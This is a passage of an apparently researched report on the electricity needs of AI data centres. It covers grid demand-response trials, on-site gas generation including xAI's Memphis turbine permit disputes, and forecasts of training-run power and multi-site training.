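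On 1 and 3 May 2025, as local demand peaked, the software cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours, with a 15-minute ramp at each end. The trial included 33 experiments and 212 jobs, and no job slowed by more than its label allowed. The GPUs were rated at 400 watts each, or 102 kW in total, so a 25% cut saved at most about 26 kW. Before the trial, the team had measured how each job responded to power limits, which a commercial operator could not always do.

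A second trial, in London in December 2025, was more realistic in this respect because the software didn't know which jobs would arrive. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that EPRI and National Grid, a British transmission company, sent 22 requests, some without warning, over five days to a 130 kW cluster of 96 newer GPUs. The cluster cut its power by 30% within 40 seconds in one test and by 40% in about a minute in another. It also held cuts of 10 to 40% for two to ten hours. All its jobs were training, fine-tuning or batch processing, so no users were waiting for responses.

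The same team tested interactive work by linking two clusters of 80 GPUs, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago. When they limited the power of the Ashburn GPUs for three hours, about 10% of the requests moved to Chicago. The average wait for the first piece of an answer in Ashburn rose by about 30 milliseconds, which few users would notice. But the requests came from a benchmarking program, and Chicago had spare GPUs.

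Colangelo and colleagues suggest that cutting demand by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 GW of data centres. The Duke results don't support this if 25% is the most a data centre can cut. In the 98 GW case, the cut averages about 25% over 177 hours, but it has to be deeper than that in 71 of those hours.

A 500 MW campus is nearly 4,000 times the size of the London cluster. EPRI's *DCFlex Data Center Flexible Load Initiative* (2026) lists a commercial-scale test in Manassas, Virginia. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes the Aurora AI Factory, which its partners designed to test flexibility across a whole campus. Neither project appears to have published results.

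### Commercial contracts

Google has gone furthest commercially. *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026), published in March, reports that Google's long-term utility contracts included 1 GW of demand response. The Star's *Google expands utility deals to curb data‑center power use during peak demand* (2026) names the utilities as Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power, DTE Energy, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority. That 1 GW is far larger than any trial but only about 1% of Duke's 76 GW.

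Other companies are following. Emerald AI raised $150 million in August 2026, according to *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (Dina, 2026). In September it founded the AI Energy Management Alliance with Google and NVIDIA. *Data centers can be good citizens* (Sivaram, 2026) puts the alliance's initial membership at 18. The alliance says flexible operation could fit roughly 100 GW of data centres onto the existing grid. Johnson and colleagues consider about half of that practical, and less if developers build in the places they have announced.

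### Ways to reduce demand

| Method | Speed | Duration | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or pause training and batch work | Under a minute in London | Up to 10 hours in London | Work finishes later |
| Move requests to another region | 15-minute ramp in Virginia | 3 hours in Virginia | Needs spare chips elsewhere |
| Use smaller models | About 10 seconds in a simulation | 4 hours in a simulation | Small savings |
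| Batteries | Almost immediate | Typically 4 hours | Expensive if rarely used |
| Backup generators | After start-up | As long as fuel and permits allow | Pollution |

The third method sends easy questions to models that need less power. *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 GPUs and cut their power use by up to 16% without delaying any requests, provided that either model could answer the questions adequately.

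Reducing computing work is rarely enough to achieve the deepest cuts in grid demand. Patel and colleagues found that an idle GPU still draws 10 to 20% of its rated power, so a data centre that paused every job would cut its demand by at most 90% unless it also switched machines off. Batteries and generators can cover the whole load while the computers keep running.

Combining batteries, generators and flexible computing may be cheapest. For the least congested of the four constrained sites, Brancucci and colleagues chose 49 MW of four-hour batteries, 11 MW of gas generators and the ability to cut computing by 25% for up to 20 hours a year, plus some solar panels to lower the electricity bill. The worst site needed around 600 MWh of batteries, but covering its longest cut in grid power would take 2,299 MWh, so most of that energy had to come from elsewhere.

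Pollution rules limit how often data centres can run their backup generators. Virginia has passed a law encouraging utilities to offer demand-response programmes to large customers, but Freedman (2026) reports in *Some large Virginia customers face hurdles to using generators* that signing up is still a difficult decision.

### What an idle hour costs

At the ratios Epoch AI uses, one megawatt of facility power supports about 328 accelerators. If each rents for $3 an hour, idling them all for an hour loses about $980 in rent.

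A battery's cost per hour of use depends mostly on how often it runs. Suppose a four-hour battery costs $250 per kilowatt-hour of storage, and the owner must recover 12% of that each year. Backing up one megawatt then costs $120,000 a year, excluding charging.

| Source of the cut | Use per year | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | Any | $980 |
| Battery, for grid cuts only | 22 MWh | $5,500 |
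| Battery, also cycled on 300 days to lower bills | 1,200 MWh | $100 |

On these assumptions, idling the chips is cheaper than buying a battery that runs only during rare cuts. The battery becomes cheaper if it is used at full power for about 122 hours a year, or if it can earn money on other days. Slowing chips down can cost less than idling them, because modest power limits usually reduce a chip's output by a smaller percentage than its power.

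Both costs are small compared with the value of an early connection. At the same rent, a megawatt of chips running all year earns $8.6 million, and a 0.25% cut reduces that by about $21,500. If waiting for firm service would leave the chips unused, even the 2% loss in the region that includes Virginia would be worth accepting.

### Why operators resist

The reluctance of many operators is therefore better explained by their promises of near-constant service to customers than by lost rent. A company that rents out computers may not know which jobs it can safely pause, and a customer with a deadline gains nothing from the company's earlier grid connection. Colangelo and colleagues expect that operators will have to offer lower prices or more computing to customers who accept interruptions.

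Operators also don't know what they would be agreeing to. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reports that data centres and utilities still lack common operating guidelines. EPRI has proposed five classes of flexibility. Class A covers rare events of up to five hours with a day's notice, while Class C also covers events of 24 hours or more. *PJM Uses Demand Response on Nine Days Amid Rising Data Center Load* (EconoTimes, 2026) counts nine such days in 2026 up to 15 October. That figure is a limited guide to how often operators would have to reduce demand, because data centres that connect without new power plants would make such days more common.

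Grid operators, by contrast, worry that data centres won't cut their demand when asked. PJM's market monitor has argued that PJM can't yet direct individual data centres as it directs power plants. Energy Central cites modelling in which capacity costs rise from about $400 million to more than $5.4 billion if 10% of new AI load fails to respond. Silicon Valley Power, a Californian utility, is working with NVIDIA and Emerald AI on a pilot that lets the utility see a data centre's demand in real time and send it instructions.

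## Can AI companies generate their own power?

A company that can't get a grid connection soon enough can build a power station on its own side of the electricity meter. Engineers call this behind-the-meter generation. American developers plan tens of gigawatts of it, nearly all using natural gas, but only about 2 GW was operating by mid-2026.

### Bridge power, off-grid sites and existing power stations

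Most developers want their own plant as "bridge power" until the grid connection is ready. In *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis of 59 American projects by the data firm Cleanview, Thomas describes a 366 MW plant for Meta's data centre in El Paso, Texas. Its 813 small gas generators will run off-grid for five years, after which the local utility may connect them to its network. Bridge plants can also serve as backup once the data centre is connected to the grid, so developers don't have to buy diesel generators.

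Other developers intend to stay off the grid permanently. Two campuses under development in West Virginia and Utah would have no utility connection. Companies such as VoltaGrid will own and run the generators under long-term contracts, much like a private utility.

A data centre can also connect directly to an existing power station. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, give the example of a 760 MW data centre beside a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County, Texas. Using an existing plant avoids the wait for a new one, but in this case leaves as little as 339 MW for other customers. Texas regulators approved the arrangement in May 2026 on condition that, within 30 minutes of an order from ERCOT, the plant returns its full output to the grid and the data centre cuts its demand or switches to backup.

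### Why an isolated site needs spare generators

The American grid supplies power about 99.93% of the time, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). That leaves about six hours a year without power. The grid can keep running when a power station fails because hundreds of others share the load, whereas an isolated site has to buy its own spare generators.

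A data centre that draws 200 MW needs seven 30 MW gas turbines to carry its load. If each turbine is available 95% of the time and they fail independently, all seven are available only 70% of the time (0.95⁷). The table shows the effect of adding spares.

| Turbines | Total capacity | Capacity above the load | Hours a year short of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 210 MW | 5% | 2,640 |
| 8 | 240 MW | 20% | 500 |
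| 9 | 270 MW | 35% | 73 |
| 10 | 300 MW | 50% | 9 |
| 11 | 330 MW | 65% | 1 |

Pandey and colleagues give an example with nine turbines. Seven run, an eighth starts if one fails, and the ninth allows for maintenance. On the assumptions above, the owner would need eleven for the supply to be more reliable than the grid. Scheduling maintenance carefully would help, but a broken gas pipeline could stop every turbine at once.

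Large turbines burn less fuel than small engines, but their backup capacity is expensive. Two 200 MW turbines serving a 200 MW load would provide twice the capacity needed, and both would still be out of service at the same time for about 22 hours a year. Hundreds of small engines need much less spare capacity. At OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, VoltaGrid is installing 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of IT power. Most of the difference covers cooling, and Pandey and colleagues attribute only 10 to 17% to spares.

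Training can resume after an outage, but answering users' requests needs steadier power. Developers therefore often start with training and add other work once the site is connected to the grid.

### xAI in Memphis

In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX, turned a disused appliance factory in Memphis into the Colossus 1 data centre. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that xAI installed 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs in 122 days. At 700 watts each, the chips alone could draw 70 MW, but the site could reportedly take only 8 MW from the grid at first. xAI started trucking in gas generators that June. It installed 422 MW of turbines there, according to Works in Progress.

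The turbines had trouble keeping up with the chips' changing power demand. Holbrook and colleagues report that demand swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which twisted the turbines' shafts and shortened their life. In response, xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth the load.

The turbines also caused a legal dispute over whether a gas turbine on a trailer needs the same air permit as a permanent power station. In August 2024 the county health department said that xAI's turbines had no air permit, and The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reported that temporary turbines didn't need one. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents local objectors, asked the department to investigate. According to SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, the company applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. That April,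 SELC released thermal images showing that xAI had been running more than 30.

The county approved the 15 turbines in July 2025. The Tri-State Defender reported that they would have catalytic equipment to reduce nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. xAI said the equipment would make the site "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country", according to WREG, a Memphis television station. SELC and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, have challenged the permit.

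For its next data centre, Colossus 2, xAI chose a site a few hundred metres from the Mississippi border and put the power plant on the other side, in Southaven. This made Mississippi responsible for the air permit, and the state let temporary turbines run for up to 12 months without one. The NAACP alleges in its complaint that xAI installed and began operating 27 turbines there between August and December 2025. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restated its decades-old policy that such turbines need a permit, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

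Mississippi approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines for xAI's data centre in March 2026. Around 20 turbines were already powering the data centre, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. The NAACP's lawsuit concerns the turbines' earlier operation without a permit. The Trump administration tried to intervene, arguing that the data centre was critical to the military (Moltzen, *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP*, 2026). Earthjustice, which supports the lawsuit, announced that the judge had rejected the government's attempt to stop it (*Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026).

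On 30 October 2026 the judge also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. The finding removes one of xAI's main defences, but the court hasn't yet decided whether the company broke the law.

The plant's emissions are also disputed. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged emissions at more than 5,000 tons of NOx a year, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, a carcinogen. Holbrook and colleagues use 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour as an example rate for a plant with good controls. At that rate, 1.2 GW of generation running all year would emit about 1,160 tons, so the alleged figure implies much weaker controls or more turbines.

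By May 2026 xAI's two sites had 1,498 MW of gas turbines in operation. Colossus 1 has since moved from bridge power to the grid as its main supply. Colossus 2 has depended mostly on the turbines at Southaven, though the 500 kV link that Musk announced in November could change that. xAI has also ordered 1.9 GW of large turbines from Doosan, a Korean manufacturer, so it doesn't seem to be counting on the grid alone. E&E News quotes a commitment that xAI will develop its own power for every additional data centre.

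### OpenAI in Abilene

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, depends much less on its own generators. Its developer, Crusoe, finished installing ten gas turbines in January 2026, five from GE Vernova and five from Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary. They can supply 360 MW, or 30% of the campus's 1.2 GW peak. The turbines let training begin before the full grid connection was ready and can provide backup afterwards.

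Crusoe has ordered 29 of the GE Vernova turbines, with a total capacity of nearly 1 GW, although some may go to other sites. OpenAI is taking a different approach at the larger Shackelford County campus, also in Texas, which will run off-grid on VoltaGrid's engines.

### The turbine backlog

The largest gas turbines are the hardest to buy. GE Vernova (2026) told investors in July that it had 116 GW under contract, made up of 53 GW of orders and 63 GW of reservations for future production. It shipped only 3 GW that quarter. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports that the company aims to build turbines at a rate of 20 GW a year in late 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output rises steadily between those dates, building the 116 GW would take until early 2031. Jaffe (2026) also gives 2031 as the delivery date for new orders, and puts the backlogs of Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi at 69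 GW and 35 GW.

Utilities and other customers also buy these turbines, so data centres can't count on getting them. Some buyers have ordered turbines without having a site, hoping to resell their places in the queue. Holbrook and colleagues found one place that sold at 16% above the turbine's fixed price, or 46% above once all costs were included.

The shortage has pushed developers towards smaller and less conventional machines. Crusoe agreed to pay Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a generator, $1.25 billion for 1.21 GW of turbines, or about $1,030 per kilowatt. Another supplier rebuilds engines from old Boeing 747s to generate power. Developers are also ordering far more piston engines, which fewer utilities want. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with off-grid data centre orders of several hundred megawatts each, up from 12 a year earlier.

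### Comparing the options

Combined-cycle plants use the hot exhaust from a large gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine, so they can turn about 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity. Small gas turbines usually run without a steam turbine. Piston engines work like car engines, while fuel cells convert gas to electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

Most suppliers don't publish a price per megawatt-hour (MWh), but it can be estimated from the purchase price and fuel use:

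Cost per MWh = annual cost of the equipment ÷ MWh produced a year + cost of fuel per MWh

The table assumes that an owner recovers 12% of the purchase price each year, that gas plants average 75% of their rated output, and that gas costs $4 per million British thermal units (BTU). For example, if a small turbine costs $2,000 per kilowatt and uses 10,000 BTU per kilowatt-hour, equipment costs $37 per MWh and fuel costs $40, for a total of $77 before maintenance.

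| Option | Delivery time | Cost per MWh | CO₂ per MWh on site | Largest project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle turbines | 2031 for new GE Vernova orders, then about 2 years to build | $59–78 | 300 kg | 1.9 GW of large turbines ordered for xAI |
| Small turbines | 1–3 years; weeks if rented | $61–77 | 450–540 kg | 1.5 GW operating at xAI's sites |
| Piston engines | 15–24 months | $63–71 | 425–450 kg | 2.3 GW in Shackelford County |
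| Fuel cells | Weeks to install, but factory output is limited | $79–101 | 320–370 kg | 2.45 GW planned in New Mexico |
| Solar with batteries | 1–2 years (assumed) | About $134 | None | 12 MW of solar operating in Nevada |
| New nuclear | 2030 or later | $150–230 | None | 4.5 GW planned in Texas |

The purchase prices for small turbines, engines and fuel cells come from Pandey and colleagues. The other costs are rougher estimates, based on $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt for a combined-cycle plant and $10,000 to $15,000 per kilowatt for a reactor running at 90% of capacity. The solar estimate is based on 5 kilowatts of panels, at $1,100 per kilowatt, and 17 kilowatt-hours of batteries, at $250 per kilowatt-hour, for every kilowatt of steady supply.

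A complete off-grid gas plant may cost more than the table suggests. Holbrook and colleagues estimate about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. If the plant has as much spare capacity as Shackelford's, that equals about $3,000 per kilowatt of generator capacity, which would add roughly $20 to $30 per MWh to the estimates for small turbines and engines.

Fuel cells avoid most local pollution, but nobody had run a plant larger than tens of megawatts by the end of 2025. Bloom Energy, the leading maker, could produce 1 GW of fuel cells a year and planned to double that by the end of 2026. Even at the doubled rate, the New Mexico project alone would take more than a year of its output.

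Solar panels need no fuel or air permit, but an off-grid site has to store enough energy for the night and for cloudy weather. Crusoe and Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, combine 12 MW of solar with 63 MWh of used car batteries at a small data centre in Nevada. Even with the grid as backup, it reached 99.2% availability over seven months, which would mean 70 hours of downtime over a year.

Nuclear plants supply steady power without carbon emissions, but new reactors will arrive too late for most current projects. Fermi America plans four reactors totalling 4.5 GW in Texas, but its first 2 GW of power will come entirely from gas. Meta has agreed to buy 2.1 GW from existing nuclear plants while building gas plants for its Ohio data centres. Buying power from an existing reactor doesn't give the country more electricity unless the deal keeps the reactor open or raises its output.

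### How much is real?

Thomas's count in the middle of 2026 separates working plants from announcements:

| Status in the United States | Projects | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 MW | 2.2% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 MW | 1.2% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 MW | 36% |
| Announced | 33 | 53,291 MW | 60% |

xAI's two sites account for three quarters of the operating capacity and Abilene for most of the rest. The fourth site is in Sterling, Virginia, where Vantage Data Centers runs eight turbines with a total capacity of 132 MW. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that Vantage brought them in after the utility said a grid connection would take many years.

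Other counts of planned capacity are higher. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) gives 114 GW planned worldwide in March, including 7.5 GW under construction. Different definitions of construction probably explain much of the gap between that 7.5 GW and Thomas's 1.1 GW, since Thomas also lists 7.8 GW at American sites where work on the data centre has started, even if the generators haven't arrived. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026) cites a count of 189 GW of gas plants planned for on-site use at American data centres, roughly double the total six months earlier.

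A permit is weak evidence that a plant will open, because permits can be quick and inexpensive to get. Holbrook and colleagues found that a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas received its permit 26 days after applying, for a fee of $900. Binding equipment orders are better evidence. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of these orders for AI sites, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. But a developer can lose its tenant or gas supply after ordering, and some turbines from failed projects are already for sale.

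Thomas expects 2.8 to 3.2 GW of on-site capacity to be operating by the end of 2026, and 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts more than 40 GW by 2028. Even if capacity reaches 13 GW in 2027, it would have to at least triple in a year to meet that forecast.

### Objections and replies

Pollution is the objection most likely to stop a project. In the US, a plant usually needs a full federal review if it would emit more than 250 tons of any major pollutant when running at full power all year. The limit is lower in areas with poor air quality. At Holbrook and colleagues' example emission rate for nitrogen oxides (NOx), a plant reaches 250 tons at about 259 MW, which is small for an AI campus.

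The developers of Project Jupiter, an Oracle and OpenAI campus in New Mexico, tried to stay below the limit by splitting their gas plant in two. One half could have emitted 521 tons of NOx a year, but they asked for a cap of 248.9 tons. State officials considered a cap so close to the limit unenforceable. The developers lowered it to 245 tons, the public sent in about 7,155 comments, and the developers withdrew the plan in April 2026. They now propose fuel cells that would emit about 37 tons in total, but the state's supreme court paused the permit process in August.

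Gas supply is a separate obstacle. Project Jupiter's pipeline was due to open on 15 August 2026, but construction hadn't begun by then. The pipeline company has moved the date to February 2027, and Holbrook and colleagues expect gas to arrive two or three months later. Developers in Texas can often build a pipeline faster, and suppliers can truck in compressed gas while a site waits.

Critics also question whether an isolated plant can match the grid's reliability. Batteries can smooth a training job's swings in power demand, but short circuits are harder to handle. Turbines and engines can briefly deliver five to ten times their normal current during a short circuit, enough to trip an ordinary circuit breaker. Batteries, solar panels and fuel cells deliver only 1.2 to 2 times their normal current, so a site without turbines or engines needs extra equipment or different protection. Swings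 in demand can also worsen pollution, because a turbine's low-NOx burners work properly only above about half power.

Developers mostly concede that their own power costs more than the grid's, but say that waiting for a grid connection would cost them even more. Thomas calculates that Microsoft will pay the data centre company Nebius $11.6 million a year for each megawatt of computing in New Jersey. An extra $50 per MWh for electricity would add at most $438,000 a year for each megawatt.

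The final objection is that a plant may no longer be needed once the site connects to the grid. Developers reply that they can keep it as backup, sell power to the grid or move the generators elsewhere. Small turbines and engines suit all three uses because they start quickly and are easier to move. Fuel cells are probably too slow for emergency backup, and their stacks need replacing every five or six years. Used turbines sell well today because new ones are scarce, but their value could fall sharply if many sites connected to the grid just as manufacturers cleared their backlogs.

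## How much power will the largest training runs need, and must it be in one place?

Companies can divide most AI work among many data centres, but the chips training a large model have to exchange results every few seconds. Developers have therefore usually kept each training run in one place, which then needs a very large power supply.

### From arithmetic to megawatts

Researchers measure the computing that goes into a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The power a training run needs is

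Power = total FLOP ÷ (duration in seconds × utilisation × peak FLOP per joule)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves, usually 30 to 40%. The last term, efficiency, also accounts for the energy used by cooling and other overheads.

xAI's Grok 3 model is a useful example. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI prepared, puts its training at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP over perhaps 120 days, or 10.4 million seconds. Each of its H100 chips could perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and drew 1,500 watts including overheads, which is 6.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. At 35% utilisation, the run needed

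4 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.04 × 10⁷ × 0.35 × 6.7 × 10¹¹) = 164 million watts

That is close to the 150 MW that EPRI gives for the cluster's peak capacity.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, from October 2025, considers a hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 125 times as large. For a 100-day run on GB200 racks at 30% utilisation, the formula gives 10.5 GW, only 64 times as much power. The newer racks perform 2.8 times as many operations per joule, though much of that gain comes from using 8-bit numbers instead of more precise 16-bit ones.

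The same formula links the growth rates:

Growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

If training compute quadruples each year while runs get 26% longer and chips get 40% more energy-efficient, the power needed for a run grows about 2.3 times a year (4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4)).

### Forecasts for 2030

EPRI forecast in August 2025 that the largest training run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Epoch AI set ranges for three annual growth rates: 3.6 to 4.9 times for compute, 33 to 52% for efficiency and 10 to 20% for training duration. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and combined them. In the median result, power demand grew 2.6 times a year, and 80% of the results lay between 2.2 and 2.9.

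The trend line for the power used by the largest training runs stood at about 80 MW at the start of 2025. It would reach 4.1 GW by the start of 2030 if power grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, or 16.4 GW if it grows by a factor of 2.9. Starting from Grok 3's 150 MW instead would nearly double both figures.

Epoch AI expected the power needed for the largest training runs to grow faster than its historical rate of 2.2 times a year, because runs can't keep getting longer. Many already last about 100 days. A run of more than 14 or 15 months would probably produce a worse model than one that started later, with better chips and methods, and finished at the same time. If runs stop getting longer, a company needs more chips at once, and so more power, to keep compute growing at the same pace.

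But it could also accept slower growth in compute, so the three rates aren't independent. More efficient chips might likewise lead to larger runs instead of lower power use. The forecast doesn't model limits on electricity supply, and EPRI considers the high end less achievable. The biggest uncertainty is how long compute can keep quadrupling, because the cost of hardware also roughly doubles each year.

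*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, April 2025) extrapolated from computing sites instead of training runs. It found that the power needs of leading systems had doubled about every 13 months since 2019. If that trend continued from the 300 MW of Colossus 1 in March 2025, the leading system would need 9 GW in June 2030. Pilz and colleagues thought the main obstacle would be finding that much power in one place, and that companies might avoid it by splitting training runs between sites.

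In September 2026, Epoch AI compared the sites planned up to May 2028 with the trend in the power of record-breaking sites. Two expansions due by early 2027 roughly follow the trend, but the three record sites due in 2028 have only about half the power the trend predicts. The table adds a 2028 figure calculated from the 13-month doubling time.

| Basis | What it measures | May 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
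| Pilz and colleagues, April 2025 | Largest site | 2.3 GW | 9 GW |
| EPRI, August 2025 | Largest training run | 1–2 GW (for 2028) | 4–16 GW |
| Epoch AI's trend, September 2026 | Largest site, IT power | About 4.5 GW | – |
| Planned sites, September 2026 | Largest site, IT power | 2.3 GW | – |

A separate trend fitted to the planned sites gives growth of 1.5 times a year, compared with 2.3 times for the past records. At the slower rate, the largest site would have about 5.3 GW of IT power in June 2030, or 6.3 to 7.4 GW including cooling and losses. Epoch AI treats the planned sites as weak evidence of a slowdown, because the historical trend rests on only six records and construction dates often change.

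### How the forecasts have fared

So far, sites have grown faster than Pilz and colleagues' trend. The trend implies about 870 MW for early November 2026, when Epoch AI put the IT power of the largest site, New Carlisle, at 1,037 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest in Epoch AI's 2028 list, would also be above the trend once its cooling is included. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI judged that campuses of 1 to 5 GW would likely be possible by 2030. The first campus reached 1 GW about four years before that date.

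EPRI's estimate of total AI capacity was too low. EPRI assumed 10 GW worldwide in 2025 and growth of 60 to 70% a year in most of its scenarios, which would give at most 17 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later used chip sales to estimate about 30 GW.

The forecast for individual runs is harder to check because companies disclose little about them. *Power & grid demand*, a website that republishes Epoch AI data, still lists xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest run on record. Companies have probably done larger runs without publishing enough detail for anyone to estimate their size. The size of a site doesn't show how much power a single run used, either. Epoch AI lists three companies as users of Colossus 2, so a single run may never have used the whole campus.

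### How to split a run between sites

The simplest way to train one model at several sites is data parallelism, which GPUs already use within a cluster. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes a share of every batch in proportion to its computing capacity. The sites then exchange and combine their gradients, the changes each has calculated for the model's parameters, before starting the next batch.

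Within each site, engineers still divide the model among many racks, which needs much faster links than those between sites. Exchanging the gradients takes

Exchange time = cable length × 5 microseconds per kilometre + gradient size ÷ bandwidth

Epoch AI's hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, its gradient is about 1.15 petabits, or 1.15 million gigabits. The next table shows how long it would take to send the gradient over three kinds of link, excluding the delay from distance.

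| Link | Bandwidth | Time to send the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Business internet connection | 10 gigabits a second | 32 hours |
| MAREA transatlantic cable | 200 terabits a second | 5.8 seconds |
| Epoch AI's design | 6 petabits a second | 0.19 seconds |

Distance matters much less than bandwidth. A signal needs only 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km through optical fibre.

### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

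Epoch AI's design would join 23 sites between Illinois, Georgia and the Philadelphia area in a 4,800 km ring of fibre. Each site would be next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of unused capacity on average. Together they would power about 51,000 GB200 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs.

The model would learn from 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of 1.1 billion, which means 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the sites would have to process each batch in about 4.8 seconds. If computing stopped during each 0.22-second exchange of gradients, the run would take less than five extra days. The delay could be shorter, because the sites could start sending parts of the gradient before they had finished calculating the rest.

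The batch size is an important assumption. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but above a certain size, extra data barely improves each update. Epoch AI extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from published experiments, whereas DeepSeek v3 used at most 63 million. A batch of 63 million tokens would take only 0.27 seconds to process, so the same exchange time could lengthen the run by about 80%.

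| Part of the design | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Fibre and installation | $290 million |
| Network switches | $120 million |
| Data centre construction | $90 billion |
| GB200 racks | $150 billion |

The network would add less than 0.2% to the cost of the buildings and racks. Idle chips would cost more than the network. At a rent of $3 per GPU-hour, five extra days would cost about $1.3 billion, so more bandwidth would probably be worth paying for.

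Power supply is a weaker part of the design. The grid needs these gas plants mainly at peak hours, and the largest, in Maryland, produces just 2% of what it could in a year. Many of the 23 plants are in the territory of PJM, which is already short of capacity at those hours. Epoch AI accepts that these particular plants probably couldn't supply that much power. The sites could draw less power at peak times, and training could continue more slowly, with a constrained site processing a smaller share of each batch.

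Splitting the run across sites also wouldn't remove the swings in power demand that training causes. If computing paused for each exchange of data between sites, demand at all 23 would dip together about every five seconds, a cycle slow enough to excite oscillations between regions of the grid. The dips would be short, but the sites would still need energy storage or chip-level smoothing.

### Why large sites come first

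Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they split their largest runs this way. Long links add points of failure and make it harder to schedule work and save the model's progress. Developers would also need permits in several states. A future training method might need more communication than the links could carry, whereas a single large site can run any method designed for several smaller ones.

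At around 10 GW, the case for several smaller sites becomes stronger. The highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, and utilities hesitate to build for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. Several smaller sites spread that risk. But on-site generation has since made large single sites somewhat easier. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no AI data centre planning more than 1 GW of off-grid power, but VoltaGrid is now installing 2.3 GW at OpenAI's Shackelford County campus.

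### Exchanging data less often

Sites can also reduce communication by compressing their gradients or by training separately for many steps before they combine results. DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training) is based on the second approach. If the sites in Epoch AI's design exchanged results once every 100 batches, they would need about 60 terabits a second, less than a third of the transatlantic cable's capacity, instead of 6 petabits.

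*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's latest version of DiLoCo. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a test that trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The test used 236 times less bandwidth than training that synchronises at every step, and the model did as well on standard language benchmarks as one trained in a single data centre. Sending a full 16-bit gradient over those links would take 38 to 96 seconds, so exchanging one after every batch would have left the chips idle most of the time.

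A failure at one site delays only the next combined update, and sites with different generations of chips can work at their own pace. But Epoch AI's hypothetical model is 6,000 times larger than the one in this test. Copies of a model that train separately also diverge, and it isn't clear how well infrequent exchanges would correct that at such a scale.

### Multi-site training so far

Google has the longest public record of training models across multiple sites. EPRI cites Jeff Dean, one of Gemini's leaders, as saying that Google trained Gemini 1.5 in data centres in more than one metropolitan area. Google has also reportedly built clusters that link sites 15 to 50 miles apart. In May 2025, NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

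Microsoft has said it wants to train models across several regions. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who estimates that Microsoft's contracts with fibre companies are worth more than $10 billion. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on "scale-across" networking, which joins data centres in different regions into one cluster.

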